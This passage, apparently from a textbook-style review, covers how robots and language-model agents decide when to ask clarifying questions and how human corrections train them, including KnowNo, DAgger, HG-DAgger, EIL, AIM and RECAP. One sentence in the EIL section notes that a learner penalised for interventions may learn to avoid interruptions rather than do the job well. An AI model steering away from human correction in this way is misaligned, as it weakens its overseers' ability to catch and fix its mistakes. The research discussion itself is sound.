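Here *p* is the probability of each possible goal. Two goals at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit. A truthful answer to the laptop question reduces this to zero, supplying one bit. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how likely each answer is. "Should I keep the path short?" has an expected gain of zero because the answer is yes under both goals. If the teacher gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the laptop question's expected gain falls to about 0.53 bits.

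Information can also be useless. While the laptop stays where it was, both goals favour the same path, so the answer would change nothing. If someone moves the laptop to the right-hand side, the two paths score as follows, with the same rewards as before:

| Goal | Straight across | Along the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | −1.0 | −3.4 |
| Keep to the right | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Average at 50% each | −2.0 | −2.4 |

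If the robot doesn't ask, it should go straight across, for an average reward of −2.0. If it asks first, it can choose the better path under either goal and gets −1.0 or −1.4, an average of −1.2. Knowing the answer therefore raises the average reward by 0.8, and the robot should ask if the penalty for interrupting is smaller than that. This improvement is called the *value of information*.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to requests in everyday language, without a prewritten list of goals. Its system, REVOIR, uses an LLM to generate possible meanings of the request and simulate how the person would answer a question under each one. It then estimates how much the answer would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

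In a simulated household where people had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of them. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less and relied on the corrections, while the other methods asked more. LLMs played all the users, and in the household test REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started work.

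The cost of a mistake matters as much as the cost of a question. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, consider a robot that has just failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. They measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

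acting: 11 − 10*p*

asking: 6 − 1.5*p*

The robot should ask when *p*, its chance of being right, is below about 59%. If it is right 40% of the time, asking has an average penalty of 5.4, compared with 7.0 for acting. If it is right 80% of the time, it should act, because the average penalty is 3.0, compared with 4.8 for asking. Lowering the penalty for each question to 1 raises the threshold to 82%. If that penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

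A robot may also need to refuse an instruction. *CATWAY* (2026) gives the robot a list of penalties set by its operator. In one list, the penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction, 20 for carrying out an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a clear instruction. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot should ask when the chance of ambiguity exceeds about 17%. If the doubt is about safety, it should ask when the chance that the instruction is unsafe exceeds about 5%, and refuse when that chance exceeds 60%.

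### Asking for a label, a demonstration or a feature

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) studied three kinds of question. In a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a *demonstration query*, the robot sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show it what to do. In a *feature query*, the robot asks whether some aspect of the task matters or what values it may take.

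They first studied what people ask. Twelve participants watched videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to stand for a sandwich, and then questioned the experimenter. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. Most questions could be answered yes or no, and 62% involved handling or pointing at something. One participant held a block in several different ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can also use movement to ask about properties that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of its wrist.

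In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two questions about each skill.

| Query | In the cup example | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who ranked it smartest | People who ranked it easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Is this path right?", after carrying the cup along it | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
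| Demonstration | "Can you show me with the laptop on the right?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | "Does the distance from the laptop matter?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

The difference in smartness was statistically significant, but the difference in ease was not. Feature queries took longer to answer than label queries, mainly because a few participants did not understand them at first. A plain yes could also mislead the robot. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal but later wrote in the survey that it would work only with a full box.

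Cakmak and Thomaz scripted the robot's questions in advance and paired each kind with a single skill, so they measured how people reacted to the questions, not how much the robot learned. Other work suggests that feature queries also help robots learn. Basu, Singhal and Dragan found in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) that adding feature queries to questions about which of two movements a person preferred gave the robot more information sooner. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), feature queries sped up learning for all nine concepts tested.

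Questions also show the teacher what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) gives the example of a robot that offers a choice of movements that all stack the dishes, but at different heights. The person can guess that the robot has already learned to stack them and is unsure only about the height.

### The teacher's patience

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which 24 people taught the robot Simon concepts using paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square. Simon kept track of every definition that fitted the examples so far, and asked about the arrangement that came closest to matching half of those definitions. Ideally, either answer would eliminate half of them, so three answers could reduce eight definitions to one.

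When the robot asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 teachers taught it the exact concept, and teachers tended to overestimate how much it had learned. It learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it asked questions. Part of this improvement may have come from the teachers' practice, because they all started with the robot that asked nothing.

The teachers preferred a robot that asked questions, but some disliked being questioned after every example. Two thirds preferred a robot that asked only when invited over one that decided when to ask. The teachers sometimes ignored questions, particularly ones the robot could already answer. The questions did not shorten the lessons, because people kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept.

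One way to allow for people's limited patience is to vary the penalty for asking a question over time. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets the penalty highest just after the robot has asked something, then lowers it steadily to a minimum. The robot asks again only when the expected information gain exceeds the current penalty.

Researchers can also lower a robot's score for asking questions. *PACT* (2026) divides the robot's accuracy by one plus its average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time but asks one question at every step scores 0.45, while a robot that never asks and is right half the time scores 0.5. This measure may suit a robot that hands somebody tools, but it would be a poor one for tasks where a mistake could start a fire.

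### Choosing a threshold by conformal prediction

An operator may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to put a price on every mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method for this called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot does the following:

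1. An LLM suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM answers the multiple-choice question of which step is right. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence is high enough.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks the person to choose between them.

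LLMs can be confidently wrong, so the researchers could not just require a confidence level such as 85%. They used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the threshold from cases with known answers. Suppose a person labels the right option in 400 sample situations. Each situation's score is 1 minus the LLM's confidence in the right option. For a 15% error target, the program calculates 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounds up, and uses the 341st smallest score as the threshold. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option in which the LLM has at least 20% confidence. With 55% confidence in the plastic bowl and 30% in the metal one, it would keep both and ask.

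The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401 scores. The chance that its score is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, so the right option passes at least that often. This rate is an average over the sets of 400 cases the researchers might have collected. In their experiments they used a stricter threshold, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular set they had.

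The guarantee does not require a good LLM, but a worse one leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards answers labelled D and E. It still met the 85% target, but it would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model, PaLM 2.

On a real kitchen robot, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and the robot completed the task 76% of the time, compared with 62% and 51% without any help. A simpler method, which added options until their total confidence was high enough, also chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 81% of cases, while KnowNo asked in 67%. When a robot arm had to sort three toy foods by a person's preferences, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials, even though the target success rate was only 75%.

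The guarantee covers choosing the right step but not carrying it out, which explains the difference between 87% and 76%. It also assumes that the description given to the LLM includes all the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly. It no longer holds if the new situations differ from the calibration cases, as they might when the robot moves to another kitchen, or if someone replaces the LLM without recalibrating. The guarantee is an average, so a robot could meet it by doing very well on common instructions and badly on rare ones. It also counts putting the metal bowl in the microwave and putting an apple in the wrong drawer as equal errors.

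KnowNo decides when to ask but does not look for the easiest question to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) proposes choosing questions by both their information gain and how easily people can answer them.

### Models that misjudge when to ask

The model that controls a robot could also decide when to ask. Pathak and Krishna tested this with six fairly small open vision-language models, which looked at images of a simulated robot's failure and either named the cause or asked. They told the models the penalty for asking and varied it from 1 to 10. Three models asked almost every time at every penalty, and one asked in only 19 to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide either. One gave its confidence as 50 for every dropped object, and another gave 100 even when it answered that nobody could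 determine the cause.

Asking still helped the four models with enough data. On their own they did no better than always guessing the most common cause, but when they asked, they identified the cause in 70 to 81% of cases. However, the simulated person named the cause in the same words as the list of options. When the researchers rephrased the answers as a person might, for example "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", two of the four models fell to about 50% correct.

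Sometimes the robot did not need to ask a person. A simple program could identify the cause of a slip 99% of the time using the force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper, but at most 55% of the time using images. Four of the six models also improved when they received the force readings as text.

Symbiotic Interactive Learning (SIL), which Nwankwo and colleagues developed, does not rely on an LLM's stated confidence. It has the LLM interpret a command several times with different amounts of randomness, and measures how much the interpretations disagree. It also checks for vague wording and for commands unlike any in its memory. If the combined uncertainty is high, or if the system's estimate of what the person means no longer matches its own plan, it starts a clarification in three stages:

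1. It works out whether the doubt is about the purpose, a detail or the destination, and uses the LLM and similar past conversations to find possible meanings.
2. It ranks these and offers them as options. For "go there and return here", it might list places it has recently visited.
3. It uses the person's choice to update its estimates and stores the exchange for later.

Over 350 interactions, SIL asked for clarification about once for every two tasks it completed. It completed 90.4% of tasks, and 62.8% when the researchers switched off its uncertainty measure. GPT-4o with no memory or adaptation completed 60.1%, but that comparison favours SIL because some tasks required the robot to remember earlier conversations. SIL can also miss a misunderstanding if all the LLM's interpretations share a wrong assumption.

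### Finding out which task the person means

People often ask software agents for something before they have worked out exactly what they want. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether models could find out what the person wants. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the task the person has in mind.

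The researchers took fully specified tasks from three existing tests, covering shopping, professional work and computer commands, and rewrote each as a vague request. A request for a particular toy excavator, for example, might become "I need something to keep him busy". An LLM played the user, starting with the vague request and revealing more as the conversation went on. The model being tested could talk for up to 15 turns and had to decide when to stop and begin the task. In a separate conversation, it ranked 15 possible tasks, only one of them correct. It succeeded if the correct task was ranked first when it stopped, which would happen about 7% of the time by chance.

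Across 14 models, the average success rate was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer commands. The best single result was 61%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on computer commands. Every model did well at shopping when the task was fully specified, so the difficulty was finding out what the user wanted. GPT-5.4 usually started the task after one or two turns. Spending more turns on questions was not enough by itself, since Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns but found the right product only 16% of the time.

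The researchers ran all the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and newer models have since replaced many of them. More reasoning may not solve the problem, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when allowed to reason more.

Dai and colleagues then had 50 people take the assistant's place in the shopping test. The participants identified the right product 48% of the time, but this figure is not directly comparable to the 22 to 32%, because these requests were clearer and covered only five products. On the same products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. The standard errors were about 7 points for people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance. People beat every model on three of the products, but most models did better than people on the dog treats.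 People scored below all 14 models on a measure that gave partial credit for ranking the right product highly and subtracted a little for each turn.

When the models had transcripts of the people's conversations, the median model's success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could work out the right product from the answers, but they had not asked the questions that would have produced them.

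The researchers also checked the simulated user by having real people describe products they had bought. Three models found the right product 40.9% of the time with real users and 42.0% with simulated ones. The check included only people who already knew what they wanted, and it left out the vaguest requests.

Further training on shopping conversations helped Qwen3.5-9B somewhat. On about 300 new vague requests, its success rate rose from 15.2% to 19.6% with supervised examples, or to 23.6% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on its confidence, reducing the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong from 53% to 18.8%. In most of the remaining conversations it was still wrong but now uncertain, which gives a system a reason to ask again. On the five products from the human study, however, reinforcement learning barely raised its score, from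 26.6% to 27.5%.

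## Correcting the learner while it acts

A learner that is confident and wrong does not ask for help, so somebody has to notice the mistake and correct it. Corrections also show the learner how to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely do.

### DAgger

The best-known way to collect such corrections is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works as follows:

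1. The teacher performs the task, and a training program fits a first policy to the recordings, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the right action. The learner does not carry out these labels.
4. The system adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data.
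5. The training program fits a new policy to the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After *N* rounds, the researchers keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In an optional variant, the teacher's action replaces the learner's with probability β at each step of a rollout, and β shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Without the teacher's actions, a poor early policy may spend its rollouts in situations that a better one would never reach.

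The guarantee for DAgger is

*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *u*·*T*·ε_N + O(1)

Here *J*(π̂) is the expected total cost of the best policy from the *N* rounds, *J*(π\*) is the teacher's, and *T* is the number of steps in the task. As before, *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher then takes over. ε_N is the average error, over the situations from all *N* rounds, of the best single policy the learner can represent. O(1) is an amount that does not grow with *T*.

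The bound *u*·*T*·ε comes from comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the teacher finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step raises the cost only if it makes a mistake at that step, which happens with average probability ε and adds at most *u*. Going from a run done entirely by the teacher to one done entirely by the learner takes *T* such changes, so the total increase is at most *u*·*T*·ε.

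To keep ε low, DAgger tests each new policy on the situations that policy leads to, then trains the next policy on everything collected so far. Under the paper's assumptions, the average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, a property called *no regret*. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the error rate is 1%, and a wrong movement takes at most three steps to undo. The learner then loses at most about 3 steps, plus the constant, or about 30 if the task is ten times as long. At the same error rate, the cloning bound allows every step of the 100-step task to go wrong. But ε_N may be higher than the error rate on demonstrations, because the situations DAgger trains on are more varied and often harder. The proof also assumes a type of loss that suits simple models better than neural networks,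 and the number of rounds it requires grows with *u* and *T*.

If a mistake cannot be undone, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than cloning's. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, so a policy could score well by driving straight off the edge, after which the teacher is very easy to imitate. In their alternative, AggreVaTe, the learner drives until a random moment and tries one action, and the teacher then finishes the journey. The learner trains on the cost of that remaining journey, so it can learn that some errors matter far more than others. AggreVaTe can still fail if the teacher prefers a narrow cliff road that the learner could never manage, because the teacher's low costs make that road look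 attractive.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a person taught a linear controller to steer round a floating track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Further laps of ordinary demonstration did not improve the cloned policy, because they were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

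In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was right against one, and he often got stuck. DAgger's rollouts included those situations. Its policy took Mario an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, or 3,030 when the teacher also controlled some of the steps in the early rounds. In the handwriting task, a program used its guess at each letter to help it read the next one. DAgger raised the share of letters it read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. This gain was smaller than the one in *Super Mario Bros.*, perhaps because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the program's next input.

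### Labelling without control

Labelling every moment of every rollout is a lot of work. Welte and Rayyes (2025) point out in their survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, that this is why DAgger's teacher was usually another program.

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) tried DAgger with a human pilot and a small drone that had to fly between trees. The drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick to show which way it should go, without affecting its flight. The pilot could not see what each command would have done and often turned too hard, and learning from such labels quickly worsens a drone's performance. The pilot also reacted late when the drone turned unexpectedly. DAgger needs labels for the situations the current policy gets into, so even a bad policy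 had to be allowed to fly the drone toward trees.

The researchers added a line to the video image to show roughly where the joystick command would take the drone. The pilot could also label recordings played back at a third of the original speed, and could take over or force a landing to prevent a crash. In an indoor test with plastic trees, after three rounds the pilot no longer had to intervene. In real forests, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km.

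Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by steering it and by labelling its rollouts afterwards. With 60 runs of each kind, policies trained on the steered demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained on labelled rollouts. The labels were often inconsistent. People had to guess how the objects would move in response to an action the robot never carried out. The poorly trained robot also spent much of its time in parts of the workspace that a good policy would never visit, where the right action could be complicated.

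Laskey and colleagues also compared the methods in simulation with a perfect teacher. DAgger did better than cloning when the learner was a linear model. When the learner was a large decision tree that could represent the teacher's policy, both methods improved at the same rate. This fits the later proof by Foster and colleagues that cloning can do well when the learner can represent the teacher's policy.

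One remedy is to repair the labels. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) describes MIND MELD, which estimates each person's labelling style and uses it to move their labels closer to the correct ones. Most recent methods instead let the teacher control the robot during a correction.

### Letting the teacher take over

People steer well because they can see the effect of each movement. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger removes this feedback and that mixing in the teacher's actions does not properly restore it. If a weighted coin toss decides at each moment whether the car follows the teacher's command or the learner's, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect.

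In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learner drives until the teacher judges that it is entering an unsafe situation. The teacher then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records training data only while the teacher is in control. Each correction is therefore a short, ordinary demonstration that starts from a situation the learner got into.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They started each method with a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled moments, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time, and the researchers suspect the teacher's labels had got worse.

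Another test used a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference.

The takeovers also helped to identify risky situations. The researchers measured the learner's uncertainty by how much the outputs of its several networks disagreed. They recorded this uncertainty at each takeover and set a threshold at the average for the last quarter of takeovers, when the policy was closest to its final form. In simulated runs that started above this threshold, the car collided 12 times as often and left the road 20 times as often as in runs that started below it. HG-DAgger suits only tasks where a person can spot danger and react in time.

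A teacher can easily take over a car by turning the steering wheel, but taking over a robot arm requires a suitable device. Welte and Rayyes describe RoboCopilot, in which the teacher holds a replica of the robot's arms and can take over without a jolt. In another system, DexCap, the teacher can either take full control or add adjustments to the robot's own movements. Training on such corrections improved the robot's performance by 33% on six household tasks with two many-jointed hands.

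### What an intervention and its absence reveal

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does on its own, although a watching teacher who leaves the robot alone is probably satisfied with it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use this sign of approval in a method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). They assume that the teacher considers some actions good enough in a given situation, even if the teacher would act differently. The teacher takes over as soon as the robot's actions are no longer good enough.

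The learner gives each action *a* in situation *s* a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), where a high score is bad, and chooses the action with the lowest score. Spencer and colleagues call *Q* a value function, but it does not have to predict future costs as in reinforcement learning. It only has to satisfy three constraints as well as possible:

| What happened | Constraint on the score |
|---|---|
| The robot acted and the teacher let it continue | *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* |
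| The robot acted shortly before the teacher took over | *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* |
| The teacher was in control and chose *a* | *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ |

*B* is the boundary between good enough and bad, and the researchers set it to 0. The training program penalises each violation by its size. For instance, if the teacher accepted an action but the learner scores it 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. A constant λ sets the weight of the third constraint relative to the other two.

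The constraints on the robot's own actions address a gap in HG-DAgger. Suppose a kitchen robot carries every tin over the eggs, and the owner takes over each time to steer the arm away. A policy could copy this recovery perfectly and still carry the next tin over the eggs, because the takeover recordings don't mark the approach as a mistake. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal example of this failure. EIL avoids it by marking the movements just before the takeover as bad. The paper also proves that the first two constraints can be enough for a robot to learn to stay within the good-enough region, so it could learn from presses of an emergency stop button alone.

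In the main physical test, a one-tenth-scale car had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. Every method started with very bad settings and one full demonstration. The driver had practised intervening consistently.

| Method | Teacher's steps until the car reliably avoided collisions | Total steps until then | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Not achieved after 1,680 | Not achieved after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
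| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

EIL's few hundred steps amount to about a minute of the teacher's driving. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps, but its car weaved from side to side because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. EIL steered more like the human driver, whose steering had a jerkiness of 0.0114.

EIL can record a bad movement as good enough because the teacher wasn't paying attention, for example if the owner looks away while the robot tips a carton. When Spencer and colleagues used an inconsistent simulated teacher in a racing game, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. A learner that treats interventions as bad may also learn to avoid interruptions instead of learning to do the job well.

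The opposite problem arises when a teacher notices mistakes but corrects them badly. Some methods that Welte and Rayyes review therefore ignore the content of a correction and use only the fact that the teacher intervened. The robot then has to find a better action itself, which takes more trial and error.

### Who decides when control changes hands

HG-DAgger and EIL are *human-gated*: the teacher decides when to take over and must watch the whole time. In a *robot-gated* method, the robot calls the teacher when it needs help, so the teacher can do something else until then. In many robot-gated methods, the robot calls when the actions output by several networks differ by more than a fixed amount.

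Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how this can go wrong in simulated driving. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the learner needed help, but the networks' disagreement was too low to trigger a call. Later the learner called for help on a bend that it could already handle. Their own method, AIM, trains a network to predict when the teacher would intervene:

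1. The teacher watches the first two drives and takes over when necessary.
2. For each situation in which the teacher acted, the network learns to give the teacher's action a score of −1. It learns to give the learner's current choice a score of +1 if that choice is too different from the teacher's.
3. Training also passes high scores back to the moments that led up to a mistake, so that the robot can call before making it.
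4. The robot calls the teacher when its planned action scores higher than about 95% of those in its own earlier driving. It takes control back when its choice is close enough to the teacher's.

As the learner gets better at copying the teacher, fewer of its choices receive a score of +1, so it calls less often.

Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention, counting every step the teacher had to watch for human-gated methods but only the steps where the robot requested help for robot-gated ones. Besides HG-DAgger, they tested Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which is human-gated, and two robot-gated methods based on disagreement between networks, Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger.

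| Method | Who decides | Total steps | Share of steps with the teacher in control | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Teacher | 2,000 | 45% | 61% |
| PVP | Teacher | 2,000 | 19% | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Robot | 3,600 | 55% | 60% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Robot | 9,500 | 21% | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 7,700 | 24% | 82% |

AIM came close to its teacher's success rate of 84%. Its success rate was only 57% when it didn't pass scores back to earlier moments, so anticipating mistakes was important to the method. In situations that required hard braking or a sharp turn, AIM's choices matched the teacher's more often than those of the other robot-gated methods. After 5,000 steps, AIM's choices matched the teacher's about as often as PVP's did. In a simpler maze with doors, AIM succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 42% for Thrifty-DAgger and 20% for HG-DAgger.

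The teachers in all these tests were trained neural networks, which do not get tired or need time to react. A person who has been reading a book cannot instantly take over a moving car. Kelly et al. and Spencer et al. both warn that people find it hard to share control when the robot decides the timing. The results give the share of steps under the teacher's control, not the number of handovers, so they do not show how often a person would be interrupted. If a robot-gated learner fails to recognise a danger, there may be nobody watching to catch it.

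### Practical choices

Anyone who teaches by intervention has to make four choices, and each can go wrong in either direction.

| Choice | Starting point | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| When to take over | When the robot's behaviour is no longer good enough but is still easy to put right | Too early: the teacher does most of the work and the robot rarely makes a mistake it could learn from. Too late: there are collisions, or the robot learns violent recoveries |
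| How far back to mark the error | As far back as the decision that caused it | Too far: the robot avoids harmless actions. Not far enough: it recovers well but keeps getting into the same trouble |
| When to hand back | When the robot is in a stable situation and would now act much as the teacher does | Too early: the teacher has to take over again at once. Too late: most of the recording shows things the robot could already do |
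| How much weight to give corrections | Equal numbers of the teacher's and the robot's steps in training | Too much: the robot gets worse at parts it did well. Too little: the same interventions are still necessary after retraining |

Spencer and colleagues tested the timing of takeovers by varying how strict a simulated teacher was. A very strict teacher had to supply more steps because it prevented the varied mistakes that would have sped up learning. When the teacher was very lenient, it almost never intervened, so the learner received almost no corrections or demonstrations.

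How far back to mark the error depends on the robot as well as the teacher. The small car planned 15 steps ahead, about 3 metres, so it usually made a bad decision well before the teacher noticed the result. Spencer and colleagues therefore marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The driver's reaction time was much shorter than those 15 steps, but it would matter more for a robot that does not plan ahead. If the teacher recovers slowly, the first part of the recovery may also need to be marked as bad, so that the robot learns to avoid those situations. Choosing these settings poorly made EIL perform more like HG-DAgger but did not make it fail outright.

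AIM decides when to hand back control by checking only whether the robot and the teacher would do nearly the same thing. They might briefly agree during an emergency, for example because both would brake, so a person should also check that the danger has passed.

Corrections are usually rare, so it matters how much weight they get in training. Suppose a robot has acted alone for 9,800 steps and the teacher has controlled it for 200. If the training program draws from all the steps equally, 2% of its examples are corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression, another method in Welte and Rayyes's survey, draws half its examples from each group, so it uses each of the teacher's steps 49 times as often as each of the robot's. It favors the teacher's steps because people tend to intervene at the hardest points of a task. Keeping the robot's own steps in the data stops the policy from changing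 too much between rounds.

However, those steps include the robot's mistakes, and training on them can teach the robot to repeat them. Sometimes the teacher can't correct a mistake, for example when the robot has already dropped the carton. An extension of the method lets the teacher mark such steps as bad so that the training program leaves them out.

People in a household may also disagree about when to intervene. One might stop the arm whenever a tin comes near the eggs, while another waits until the tin is about to touch them. MEGA-DAgger, a version of HG-DAgger for several imperfect teachers, filters out unsafe demonstrations and resolves contradictory corrections before the learner trains on them.

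## Training large robot models on corrections and practice

A VLA starts with far more training than the small policies that teachers corrected in most of these experiments. Before teaching its model π\*0.6 any particular job, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and several kinds of robot.

However, a model that learns only to predict its teachers' actions can do a task no better than they did. People who steer a robot by remote control often work slowly and hesitate, and the model copies this. Its training includes no information about which of two demonstrations was better. The model is also affected by distribution shift.

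Practice can raise this limit because the model can learn from the result of each attempt. If some attempts at folding a shirt succeed sooner than others, the model can learn to prefer the actions that saved time, and may end up faster than its teachers. But a robot can't learn to prefer a good action that it never tries. A teacher can show it such an action by taking over at the right moment.

### RECAP: practice and corrections together

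Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence combined the two. Their method is called RECAP, for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. One round works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts a teacher watches and takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger.
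2. A training program fits a *value function*, a second and smaller neural network that looks at the camera images and the command and predicts how the attempt will go. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty. In a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The network divides the range of possible values into 201 bins and gives each bin a probability, and the average over the bins is its prediction.
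3. For each recorded action, the program calculates the *advantage*, which measures how much better the next second went than the value function expected.
4. The program adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to each training example. The VLA then learns to predict the recorded action from the images, the command and this label.
5. When the robot goes back to work, it always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with that label in training.

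The advantage of the action at step *t* is

*A* = (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊₄₉) + *V*(*o*ₜ₊₅₀) − *V*(*o*ₜ)

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *o* is what the robot observes, and *V* is the value function. The robot takes 50 steps per second. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 500 more steps to finish folding a shirt. If one second later it predicts only 420 more, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 500 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles the sleeve and the new prediction is 490, the advantage is −40.

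The label is positive when the advantage exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues usually set so that about 40% of the practice data qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, they let only about 10% qualify because the model already folded these reliably but slowly. The labels let the VLA learn from all its attempts, including failures, whereas some other methods discard weaker actions or give them little weight.

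RECAP makes an exception for corrections by labeling every action the teacher takes during one as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if the teacher's corrections are always good, but they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even skilled teachers correct unevenly, and that corrections don't teach finer points such as speed. They therefore rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on practice to refine the rest.

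### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, made double espressos with a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes in a factory. The robot had 200 seconds to grind the beans, brew the coffee and serve it, and any spill counted as a failure. In the hardest laundry test, it had 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt.

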